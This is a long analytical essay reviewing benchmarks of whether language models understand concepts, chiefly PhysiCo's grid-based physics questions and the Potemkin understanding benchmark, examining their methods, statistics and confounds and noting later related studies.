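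This is a claim about how the models work, which test scores don't measure directly, so Yu and colleagues needed a prediction they could check. They reasoned that a parrot should do well on questions whose answers it could have memorised, and badly on questions about the same concepts where memory is little help. They wanted evidence of both. Pairing the two kinds of question is the best idea in the paper, because earlier studies had found hard tasks that models failed but had not shown that the same models appeared to know the subject.

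But people can show the same pattern. Some of Mazur's students showed it with electric circuits, and nobody concluded that they had no access to meaning. A gap between two kinds of question is evidence of shallow knowledge in both people and models, but Bender's explanation is only one of several. Some of the models tested on PhysiCo were also trained on images, so her argument about systems trained only on linguistic form doesn't apply to them as it stands.

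### The procedure and its four principles

Yu and colleagues define the method for one concept at a time. The assessor designs several tasks about the concept, each with several questions, then puts the questions to the system and calculates its accuracy, with no pass mark set. Yu and colleagues base the method on a middle-school physics teacher's test on gravity, with questions about the inverse square law and about orbits.

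They add four principles for designing the tasks:

- Alignment: the questions should concern the concept and measure specific knowledge about it.
- A range of difficulty: some questions should be easy and some hard, so that the scores separate weaker systems from stronger ones.
- Variety: the questions should cover different aspects of the concept.
- Simplicity: the test should preferably be easy for people.

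The first and third are what any physics teacher would want. The second concerns difficulty rather than depth, so obscure facts alone could satisfy it. The fourth is optional, and Yu and colleagues give the odd reason that a test people find simple is better at highlighting the stochastic parrot effect in models. That makes sense for a demonstration but is risky for a measurement, because a designer who looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models will find a gap, whatever the cause.

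For these principles, the paper cites two 1998 works on formative assessment by Paul Black and Dylan Wiliam. *Assessment and classroom learning* reviews the research, and *Inside the black box* is a short booklet arguing that formative assessment raises standards in schools, so neither is an obvious source of rules for a final test. The paper also cites the 1997 article by Harlen and James, which does compare formative and summative assessment. The principles don't depend on these citations, but the citations don't show that classroom research on summative tests supports them. The principles also don't address how many questions are needed to judge understanding of one concept, which researchers on summative tests would stress.

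Yu and colleagues used Bloom's taxonomy to decide how deep the questions should go, reducing its six levels to two. "Low-level understanding" covers remembering a fact and putting it in one's own words. "High-level understanding" covers the other four levels, because they saw no clear boundary between those. They say the high-level questions in practice range from applying to analysing. PhysiCo does not require a model to evaluate an argument or create anything, so Maya's coin-and-feather question and her Moon experiment would have no counterpart in it.

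Even "applying to analysing" may overstate what the high-level questions test. In all of them, the test-taker must decide which concept some pictures illustrate. The revised taxonomy calls recognising that something is an example of a category "classifying", and places it at the second level, "understand". A solver must also analyse the grids before classifying them, but much of that analysis concerns the grids rather than physics.

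### What the models had to do

The low level has three tasks. In the first, a model reads a definition with the concept's name blanked out and picks the concept from four options. Most of the definitions come from Wikipedia, and Yu and colleagues also blanked out words that would give the answer away, such as "Isaac Newton" in the definition of gravity. In the second, the model again picks from four options, but it sees a picture instead of a definition. The task uses 100 photographs and other real-life pictures from an image search. In the third, the model writes its own description of the concept, with examples, and people check it for errors.

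The high-level tasks use the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which small coloured grids change from an input to an output according to a hidden rule. PhysiCo uses this format on the assumption that models have seen many number grids in training, but few that anyone had linked to a physical concept. Each question shows three pairs of grids, and the model chooses the concept they share from four options, without having to draw a grid. The chance level is therefore 25%.

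The simplest gravity example in the paper is an apple falling from a tree. An invented question in the same style might contain this pair, where 0 stands for black, 2 for red and 3 for green:

```
Input        Output
0 0 2 0      0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0      0 0 2 0
3 3 3 3      3 3 3 3
```

Anyone who looks at the coloured version sees a red square drop onto green ground. Some models received an image like that, while others received only text, with the rows of digits one after another. In the text, the 2 moves from third place to eleventh out of sixteen, and these models had to use the length of the rows to work out that it had moved down.

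Two other gravity examples illustrate deeper ideas. One shows the inverse square law, and the other shows a parabola, the path of a thrown object. Inertia keeps the object moving sideways at a steady speed while gravity makes it fall faster and faster. If it drops one row below its starting height by the first column, it will be four rows down by the second and nine by the third. A student who can explain that curve knows something about gravity that a definition doesn't contain. But the question only requires choosing "gravity" from four options. If the other three were melting, refraction and electricity, noticing that something curves downwards would be enough.

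The wrong options in PhysiCo are other concepts from the list, whereas those in the Force Concept Inventory come from misconceptions. PhysiCo's designers removed any that might also fit, so "magnet" is never an option when the answer is "gravity". This makes the marking fairer, but a wrong choice reveals little about what a model has misunderstood.

The grid questions come in two sets, Core and Associative. For the Core set, five annotators drew 1,200 pairs of grids illustrating the 52 concepts. These make 400 questions, half for development (27 concepts) and half for the test (the other 25). For the Associative set, annotators went through 500 existing ARC puzzles, picked out those that reminded them of a physical concept, and labelled 200 of them. The right answer in this set is the association the annotators agreed on, and the most common label is "mirror", with 30 questions. Some labels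 in both sets are hardly what a teacher would call concepts, such as "cut", "move" and "splashing" in the Core set and "zoom in" in the Associative set.

### The scores

On the masked definitions, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.0% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 97.3%. Two small open models, Meta's Llama-3 and Mistral, scored 88.5% and 81.0%. On the pictures, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, scored 93.7%. Human judges found no factual errors in the descriptions that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3 wrote. GPT-4's descriptions covered 90% of the properties that the annotators had drawn for the Core set, and the models could usually supply the missing ones when asked for more. The larger models could therefore state the relevant facts in words, despite their errors on the grids.

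The table gives the scores on the grid questions, with the month of each model version. The corrected scores are adjusted for guessing, so 0 means chance level. "Digits" and "image" are the two ways of presenting the grids.

| Test-taker | Input | Core test | Corrected | Associative | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | digits | 24.4% | −1% | 30.0% | 7% |
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | digits | 28.2% | 4% | 38.3% | 18% |
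| GPT-4o (May 2024) | digits | 31.3% | 8% | 35.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | image | 45.2% | 27% | 36.5% | 15% |
| o1 (December 2024) | image | 42.5% | 23% | 34.5% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (December 2024) | image | 43.2% | 24% | 36.8% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | digits | 29.5% | 6% | 55.0% | 40% |
| o3-mini-high (January 2025) | digits | 46.5% | 29% | 42.5% | 23% |
| People | same as the models | 89.5% | 86% | 77.8% | 70% |

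GPT-4's 28.2% on the Core test may be no better than guessing, because with 200 questions the standard error at chance level is about 3 points. The best models, at around 46%, were clearly above chance. After correction for guessing, their scores correspond to knowing the answer to somewhat more than a quarter of the questions, or to fewer if they could rule out some of the wrong options.

Yu and colleagues report that models trail people by about 40 points, which is right for the models named in their summary (GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini). But on the Associative set, DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, came within 23 points of people.

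The same model scored only 29.5% on the Core test, barely above chance. Yu and colleagues found that R1 tended to work out an exact rule and then try to predict each output grid from its input. That suits ARC puzzles, which have exactly one correct output, but not the Core drawings, where an annotator sketched something falling or melting and could have drawn the details differently. R1 seems to have approached the drawings as if they were ARC puzzles, rather like the formula-hunting student whom Shar and colleagues imagined. Yu and colleagues thought that a better prompt might help. If so, part of R1's low score reflects the instructions it received.

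The human scores also need careful interpretation. Three people who had no part in the design answered each question. They could ask GPT-4o to define a concept they were unsure of, which seems fair because the test isn't meant to measure memory. On part of the Associative set, people could also mark questions where none of the four options fitted. They marked 10.4% of the questions and got only a third of those right. If that part was typical, the marked questions account for about 7 of the 22 points that people lost. The rest were ordinary disagreements with the annotators. Because the answer key is partly subjective, a model's 55% on this set compares with a realistic ceiling of perhaps 80%.

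### Physics or grids?

Suppose a teacher tested a class on gravity by asking for the definition in English and for the applications in Morse code. The class would do worse on the applications, and the teacher would have no idea why. PhysiCo has a milder version of this problem, because the depth of the questions and their format change together:

| | Recognising the concept | Using the concept in an unfamiliar case |
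|---|---|---|
| In words | GPT-4: 95.0% | no questions |
| In photographs | GPT-4o: 93.7% | no questions |
| In grids | no questions | GPT-4o with images: 45.2%; GPT-4 with digits: 28.2% |

Yu and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran several controls. The most direct one tested whether GPT-4o could recognise what was in the grids. They had the model describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and say what had changed, and three people checked the answers. An answer counted as correct only if shape, colour and position were all correct. GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.7%.

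This figure allows a rough estimate of how much misreading could lower GPT-4o's score. Each question has three pairs. If GPT-4o reads 86.7% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will read all three correctly in about 65% of questions. If it understood the physics perfectly and had to guess only when it misread a pair, it would score about 74%. It actually scored 52.3% on the development questions and 45.2% on the test questions. Misreading could therefore explain a fair part of the gap between GPT-4o and people, but not most of it.

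In a second control, GPT-4o described the grids before answering. This should have helped if the model's difficulty was in turning the picture into a description, but the score on the development set barely changed, going from 52.3% to 50.7%. Having the model first recall what each of the four concepts means, a form of "chain of thought" prompting, didn't help either (46.0%). GPT-4o had put both the physics and a mostly correct account of the grids into words, and still failed to connect them. I think this is the strongest evidence in the paper.

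The remaining controls are weaker. GPT-4's score on the development questions fell from 41.3% to 39.5% when its prompt included three solved examples about other concepts, and to 32.8% with nine. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 and Mistral, training them further on smaller sets of data, one made up of number-grid exercises and another of ARC puzzles. Both models started at chance level and stayed there.

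A companion paper makes this last result hard to interpret. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), whose five authors all worked on PhysiCo, tested models with simple questions about grids of digits. GPT-4o correctly located the corners of a block of digits 91% of the time, Llama-3 4% and Mistral 0%. The test of whether familiarity with grids matters therefore relied on two models that could hardly read them. If the models still read grids poorly after the extra training, they would have scored at chance level however much physics they understood.

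Wu and colleagues also found that format can matter a lot when depth stays the same. They wrote puzzles with a single rule, such as moving a block a few steps, and presented them either as digits or as descriptions in words with coordinates. GPT-4o solved 13% of the moving puzzles from digits and 53% from words. Its score rose from 15% to 40% on copying a block, but fell from 96% to 72% on filling in a closed shape. They listed unfamiliar input formats among the three main weaknesses they found, although they thought the models had less trouble reading the digits than forming an overall picture from them. PhysiCo's summary, from the same month, attributes the low scores to "intrinsic difficulties rather than the unfamiliar grid format".

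PhysiCo's own results include a comparison of this kind. GPT-4o took the Core test twice, with the same grids, concepts and options, but with the grids shown as digits one time and as images the other. It scored 31.3% with digits and 45.2% with images. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 8% and 27%, so changing the presentation more than tripled the corrected score. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had trained on pictures illustrating physical concepts. If so, the score depends on which pictures a model was trained on. Images do not always raise scores, since GPT-4 scored about the same on the Core test with images (28.7%) as with digits (28.2%), and GPT-4o gained only a point from images on the Associative set.

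Later work on similar puzzles supports the same conclusion. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model describe each image separately, so that the descriptions could not give away the pattern, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions available. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller ARC-style puzzles, GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20%, which is still low. They also read its working on 50 of the original attempts and traced 39 of the 44 failures to misperceived grids. However, they assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, so a failure that began with a misread grid counts only as a misreading, even if the model would have reasoned badly anyway. Descriptions helped here but not in PhysiCo, perhaps because producing an exact output grid depends on details that choosing among four concepts doesn't.

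Besides reading the grids and knowing the physics, a model taking PhysiCo must notice what three different pairs have in common. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that puzzles like ARC mainly test perceptual and spatial ability, and that success on them doesn't indicate abstract thinking in general. If so, a model could understand gravity quite well and still fail PhysiCo because it is bad at this sort of puzzle, as some good physics students might be.

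The step before it is grouping the cells of a grid into objects, which people also do without any effort, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* notes.

Questions for the empty cells of the table would help separate these explanations. One kind would describe the grids in words, for example "A small object is above a surface, then it rests on the surface. Which concept is this?" If GPT-4o answered such questions correctly but failed on the same cases shown as grids, the grid format would explain the failures. Another kind would ask deep questions in ordinary language, like the one about the floating astronauts. If GPT-4o failed those too, the evidence that its knowledge of physics is shallow would be much stronger. The existing controls make it unlikely that misreading explains the whole gap for GPT-4o. They provide much less evidence about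 the models that received digits, and they can't distinguish weak physics from weak puzzle-solving in any of the models.

### Verdicts on a single concept

The procedure is meant to judge understanding of one concept, as a teacher's test does, but PhysiCo's main scores are averages over at least 25 concepts. Each concept has few questions. In the two halves of the Core set, the number ranges from 2 for nuclear fission to 12 for atmospheric pressure, and most concepts in the test half have 8.

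Eight four-option questions are too few to measure a model's understanding of a concept precisely. If a model gets about 45% right, the standard error of its score on one concept is nearly 18 percentage points, or 23 after correcting for guessing. A model that guesses every answer has about one chance in nine of getting at least four of the eight right. Over 25 such concepts, it would reach that score on about three and appear to half-understand them.

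Gravity, the paper's main example, is in the development half and has 10 questions. Yu and colleagues list the results by concept in an appendix. With images, o1 got 8 of the 10 right, and GPT-4o averaged 3.3 over three attempts. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 10 runs from 44% to 97%, and for 3 out of 10 from 7% to 65%. We can say that o1 was not guessing about gravity, but we can't tell whether GPT-4o was. o1 interpreted most of the gravity grids correctly, whereas the paper's opening illustration shows a language model that can describe gravity but cannot interpret a grid of it.

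The results for other concepts vary widely. GPT-4o with images got every buoyancy question right, averaged less than one in ten on inertia, and got every light imaging question wrong. GPT-4 with digits got 80% on inertia and 43% on buoyancy. These differences are too big to be luck alone, but they have at least two possible causes. GPT-4o may understand buoyancy better than inertia, or the buoyancy drawings may be easier to recognise. If a few annotators drew all ten in a similar way, a model that recognised one would probably recognise the others, and the ten questions would provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

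This affects the averages as well. Models tend to get questions about the same concept right or wrong together, so the 200 questions are not independent. The usual formula, which assumes that they are, gives GPT-4o's development score of 52.3% a standard error of 3.5 points. Allowing for the dependence, using the scores in the appendix, roughly doubles the standard error to 7 points. The margins that Yu and colleagues print beside their scores are smaller still (0.8 points in this case), because they measure only how much the score changed when the same model answered the same questions again. A different set of concepts could have changed the score much more. The gap of 40 points between models and people is too large to be in doubt, but the ranking of o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini and o1 on the Core test, where all four are within 4 points of each other, is very unreliable.

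A small sample also weakens another of the paper's arguments. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o solved Core examples of the same concepts before testing them on 80 Associative questions. Both scores dropped by about 3 points, which Yu and colleagues took as further evidence that the models pick up superficial patterns. With 80 questions, the standard error of each score is about 5.5 points, so the drops may be due to chance. The result is still useful because it shows that neither model improved noticeably.

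### Models since January 2025

The newest model in the paper is o3-mini (version dated 31 January 2025), and there seem to be no published PhysiCo scores for 2026 models. The 40-point gap therefore comes from models that are now nearly two years old or older. Models have improved a great deal on grid puzzles since then, so the gap is not a reliable description of current ones.

Presentation may still matter for newer models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that how a grid was presented to Gemini 3.1 Pro affected its play in an interactive puzzle far more than the depth of its reasoning did, though this comes from a single trial. Newer models also do well on some deep physics questions in a more ordinary format. Tufino (2026) gave three of them a concept inventory on relative motion that was not yet public, and their average scores ranged from 73% to 97%. PhysiCo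 has no questions of this kind, and GPT-4o and the other models in its table did not take Tufino's test, so their low scores on the grids could reflect either trouble with the format or a weak grasp of the concepts.

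## The Potemkin benchmark, where models define a concept and then misuse it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tests models entirely in text, whereas PhysiCo switched to grids for its deeper questions. Seven language models had to define concepts such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy, then recognise, write and repair examples of them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to use the concepts they had defined. The researchers call such a failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, façades that gave an illusion of substance.

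In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete a verse in that scheme with a word that rhymes with "out", and it chose "soft". When asked, it recognised that the two words do not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers, and that exams written for people may therefore be poor tests of models.

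### Why a few questions can be enough for people

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" begins its formal argument with the fact that no teacher can check a student's judgement of every possible haiku. It argues that exams work anyway because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. A student who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will keep getting haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question can expose the mistake.

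Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation f labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have. A keystone is a minimal set S of texts such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

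A person who judges everything in the keystone correctly must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on a keystone but differs from it elsewhere. Each text the model gets wrong is a potemkin.

The table shows an invented example with four texts. Three people misunderstand haiku in different ways, and a model has learned the definition but accepts any poem that looks roughly right.

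| Interpretation | A. "A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | B. Poem with lines of 5, 7, 5 | C. Poem with lines of 5, 8, 5 | D. Poem with lines of 7, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person: the pattern is 5, 8, 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person: any three short lines will do | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person: any three lines with 17 syllables will do | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model: knows the definition, judges poems by their look | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

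The definition is a keystone by itself, because everyone who misunderstands haiku rejects it. The model passes by accepting the definition, but then wrongly accepts poems C and D. Poems B and D together form another keystone, because the person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables rejects B, and the other two mistaken people accept D. The model would fail this keystone because it also accepts D.

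Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are valid tests of models if F_l = F_h. This condition is stronger than necessary, because F_l only needs to lie inside F_h. If a model's interpretation is one that a person could have, and it agrees with f* on the keystone, then by the definition of a keystone it must be f*. Suppose every model either understood haiku or thought that any 17 syllables in three lines counted as one. F_l would have two members and F_h four, but asking about the definition would still separate the models that understand from those that don't.

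A tester doesn't strictly need even that much. The test would still work if a model misunderstood haiku in a way no person ever has, as long as the misunderstanding produced a wrong answer on the keystone. The exact requirement is that no interpretation in F_l other than f* agrees with f* on S.

A potemkin therefore proves that one particular keystone is an invalid test for models, but another keystone, or a longer exam, may still be valid. Mancoridis and colleagues go further, writing that their results "invalidate using existing benchmarks as measures of understanding". Most of those benchmarks consist of exam questions, whereas the main experiment used definitions as its keystones. Their argument also doesn't rule out using exam scores to predict scores on similar questions. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same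 pool, whether or not it understands anything.

### Defining and using 32 concepts

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic decisions) and 11 psychological biases. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 each defined all 32 concepts, and Mancoridis and colleagues graded the 224 definitions themselves. A correct definition counted as passing the keystone. They then measured how well each model did on three tasks with the concepts it had defined correctly.

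- Classification. The model says whether an example is a true instance of the concept. Each literary and game-theory concept had five true examples and five false ones. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, and economics doctoral students wrote the games. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority decided.
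- Generation. The model writes an example that also meets some extra constraints, such as a theme or a word it has to include.
- Editing. The model changes an example so that it becomes an instance of the concept or stops being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of these later questions that a model gets wrong. In classification, where guessing would be right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues double the share so that guessing gives a rate of 1. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The main table of the published version gives 0.44 for classification, but this must be a misprint, because no model in that table has a classification rate below 0.47. The appendix and the preprint's main table both give 0.55.

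Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, and Qwen2-VL, from Alibaba, could both define most of the concepts, but Claude failed 23% of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62%. The differences between subjects are more revealing. The table shows the seven models' average potemkin rates in each subject, with the classification figures doubled as in the paper.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
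|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The models succeeded 84% of the time when asked to write examples of psychological biases, although each example had to show two biases and avoid a third. This suggests that they had a good grasp of the biases. They did badly only when they had to label the Reddit posts. In one post, a 19-year-old man worries that his girlfriend hides her phone from him and may not like him, and the models had to decide whether he shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people act from selfish motives. Sensible people could disagree about that. The paper doesn't report how often the three psychologists agreed, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable answers that the majority rejected.

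In game theory the pattern is reversed. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 91% of the examples correctly but failed 63% of the generation tasks. The extra constraints may partly explain these failures. One constraint for symmetric games requires all the numbers in the payoff matrix to be unique, counting both players' payoffs together. Read literally, this constraint cannot be met, because the players in a symmetric game could swap places without changing what each strategy earns, so every payoff available to one player is also available to the other.

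The literary constraints were drawn at random, so a model might have to write a slant rhyme about childhood memories that contains "nectar" and no pronouns. A model that wrote a good slant rhyme but used a pronoun would break the instructions while showing that it understood slant rhyme. The *Standards* term for this is construct-irrelevant variance.

The generation figures also rest on few answers, because each model wrote one example per concept. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all its game-theory generation tasks, but there were at most nine. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which accounts for 630 of the 791 edited answers.

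### What the rates leave out

The paper has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the tasks are not too hard for people, and print selected mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. Some of these are convincing. For example, GPT-4o stated the triangle inequality, by which any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. When asked for a possible third side of a triangle with sides 7 and 2, it gave a length that was not between 5 and 9. But selected examples can't show how often people would fail. The concepts include anacoluthon (a sudden break in grammar) and synesis (agreement by meaning instead of grammar), which many well-read people would struggle to identify even with the definitions.

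This is a serious gap because the main claim is about people. A potemkin is supposed to be a pattern of answers that no human would produce. To check this, researchers would need to give the same tasks to people who have just defined the concepts correctly. If these people failed 10% of the tasks, most of the models' failures would need a special explanation, but if they failed 35%, hardly any would.

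People also memorise definitions. A pupil who has learned the definition of a haiku by heart but judges poems by their look would have the same row in the haiku table as the model, so the definition would no longer be a keystone, even for people. Similarly, some of the graduate students Hestenes interviewed had passed years of physics exams without understanding Newton's third law. These cases don't affect the formal argument, but they weaken the case for using a definition as the keystone. Where people can also recite a definition they cannot use, a high potemkin rate mainly shows that a definition is weak evidence of understanding for anyone.

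Writing a correct definition may also be easier for a model than judging one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) concludes that models can tell when a term appears in the wrong context, but have trouble noticing that part of a definition is missing and reject some correct definitions for made-up reasons. In the formal framework, an interpretation labels texts as valid or invalid, so strictly speaking, a model passes the keystone question by accepting the correct definition. The benchmark would therefore record a pass for a model that writes the correct definition and then rejects it, even though that model has failed the keystone.

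Mancoridis and colleagues concede that one correct definition may be too little evidence of understanding. They say we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen her apply it a few times. So they simulated larger keystones, which combined the definition with up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added.

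They call this gain modest, though it more than doubles the share. Requiring ten correct answers in a row is also demanding. A test-taker with an independent 91% chance of getting each question right would manage it only 39% of the time. The simulation is better evidence that a few applied questions improve the keystone than that exams in general fail for models.

Doubling the classification error rate does not inflate the results, because with a chance level of 50% it gives exactly one minus the score corrected for guessing. Halving the classification column recovers the plain error rate, while the other two columns need no adjustment. The models got about 28% of classifications wrong, and 40% of both the generation and the editing tasks.

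The doubling changes which task looks hardest, because classification has the highest potemkin rate but the lowest share of wrong answers. The 50% chance level is also less certain for the Reddit posts than for the other examples, half of which were true. If most posts did not show the bias, a model could beat 50% by always answering no.

### Checking a model against its own answers

A model that misuses a concept might have a mistaken but stable idea of it, like the person who believes in 5, 8, 5, or its answers might not follow any single idea. The formal framework describes only stable ideas, because an interpretation gives each text one fixed label. To test how stable the models' ideas were, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an instance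 of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the second answer contradicted the first, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is the score expected from guessing.

The average score was 0.22, which means that the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62, while the other seven models scored 0.18 or lower. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, scored 0.02. Several models' scores differ by 0.01 between the preprint and the published version, but the average is the same.

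Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins reflect a deeper incoherence in how models represent concepts. The scores support this for at most two of the nine models. Qwen2-VL had the highest potemkin rates in classification and generation but scored only 0.12 for incoherence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two least coherent models, though it had the lowest potemkin rates in generation and editing. A model can also contradict itself simply because writing a slant rhyme, for example, is harder than recognising one. It may write a bad one and then judge it correctly, as people do when they reread their own drafts.

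The second automated test begins with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five new questions about the same concept and answer them. The model then graded each answer without being told who had written it. It also had to insert a subtle error into each answer and grade the altered version, so that a model that approved everything would not get a good score. Mancoridis and colleagues counted a potemkin whenever the grade differed from the expected one.

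They found a rate of 0.62, again after doubling, and describe it as a lower bound. When a model rejects its own answer, it has made at least one misunderstanding, either in writing a wrong answer or in rejecting a right one. The method misses cases in which the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. In the paper's example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong.

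The argument fails if a question is ambiguous. Suppose a model writes the question "Which falls faster, a heavy ball or a light one?" and answers that they fall together. When grading, it marks that answer wrong because in air the heavy ball usually lands first. Both answers are defensible, and they differ because the question didn't mention air. Mancoridis and colleagues say they did not find that the models wrote questions unrelated to the concept, but a relevant question can still have two good answers.

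Other disagreements have little to do with concepts either. The grading instructions require the model to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, is completely correct, so one doubtful detail is enough for a rejection. In the altered answers, the model may have failed to introduce a real error or hidden it so well that the grader missed it. The share of disagreements could therefore be higher or lower than the share of misunderstandings, so it is not a bound on the true rate.

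Even if the questions were perfectly clear, the argument would show only that at least 31% of cases contain a misunderstanding, because the models' grades deviated in 31% of cases. Doubling that figure to 0.62 also requires assuming that a model either knows how to grade an answer or guesses blindly, so 0.62 is an estimate.

The two self-checks also rank the models differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself on only 5% of its own examples but had the worst result on the MMLU questions, at 0.86. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had high incoherence but the best MMLU result, at 0.36. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.36. Nine models are too few to conclude much from a negative correlation, but we would expect a clearly positive one if both tests measured a model's grasp of concepts.

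### Models that agree with themselves and are wrong

Self-consistency is an attractive test because it needs no answer key. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) developed the idea into 12 tests and applied them to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. In each test, the model produces something with a specified property and then judges whether the property is there. In one test, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers the rewritten question. After correction for chance, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this test, with a standard error of 0.16, so it may have done no better than guessing.

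Two of the tests closely resemble the 2025 measure of incoherence. When a model judged a valid example of a concept that it had written itself, the average corrected agreement was 0.89. For invalid examples it was 0.67. Subtracting the average of these two figures from one gives an incoherence of 0.22, the same as in 2025. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so the match may be a coincidence, but it doesn't suggest that the newer models were more coherent. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in 2025, came close to perfect agreement on several of the 2026 tests. Such a large change suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of concepts and prompts.

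Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared the models' consistency with their tendency to repeat a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes (p = 0.036), after controlling for scores on a standard medical benchmark, where the models averaged 90%. This result is tentative because there were only ten models, and the link became much weaker when they left out one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. Within a single model, they detected no link between its consistency on a concept and where it went wrong.

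The result makes sense if a model can be consistent by repeating the same mistake. A model that always left the same safety warning out of its medical advice, and always approved advice without it, would be perfectly consistent. Likewise, the person in the haiku table who thinks the syllable pattern is 5, 8, 5 would write poems in that pattern and call them all haiku. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that a model understands a concept, although contradicting itself on a clear question does count against its understanding.

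### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Other researchers have found a similar gap in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want or believe. *SimpleToM* (2024) introduced a test that separates recognising a mental state from using it. In an invented example of the same style, a carton of milk has gone sour, and Tom picks it up in the shop and walks to the till. The explicit question is whether Tom knows the milk is sour. The applied questions are whether he will pay for it or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable. Leading models of the time were generally good at the explicit question and much worse at the applied ones.

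*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured this gap in three smaller models. On SimpleToM, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two options, so this is far below the 50% expected by chance, and the errors are systematic, like those of students who hold a misconception. Saxena and colleagues noticed that some wrong predictions were based on the facts of the situation and ignored what the character could know. A model making this error would predict that Tom complains about milk he has no reason to think is sour.

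They then tested whether help would close the gap. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, without any change to the model. Adding a brief round of training on a related question with its answer brought it to 69.7%. Much of the failure therefore came from the model not using information it could already produce. However, the reminder also makes the task easier, since deciding that Tom's ignorance matters is part of it. Showing Llama related questions with their answers raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

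The size of the gap also depended on the test. It ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across the three models on SimpleToM, but never exceeded 8.5 points on another benchmark, OpenToM. On a third, one model did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. A potemkin rate from a single set of tasks may depend just as much on those tasks.

### Whether newer models narrow the gap

The gap between stating an idea and using it is probably smaller in newer models, although the evidence comes from other tests. There seem to be no published potemkin rates for models released in 2026. Saxena and colleagues tested three models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they leave open whether the gap persists in the largest models.

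The clearest evidence of progress comes from *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which had AI agents discover how things work in the video game Minecraft and then apply what they had found. It describes the gap in applying knowledge as "rapidly shrinking for frontier models". Working out what they needed to know was becoming a bigger obstacle for the agents than applying it.

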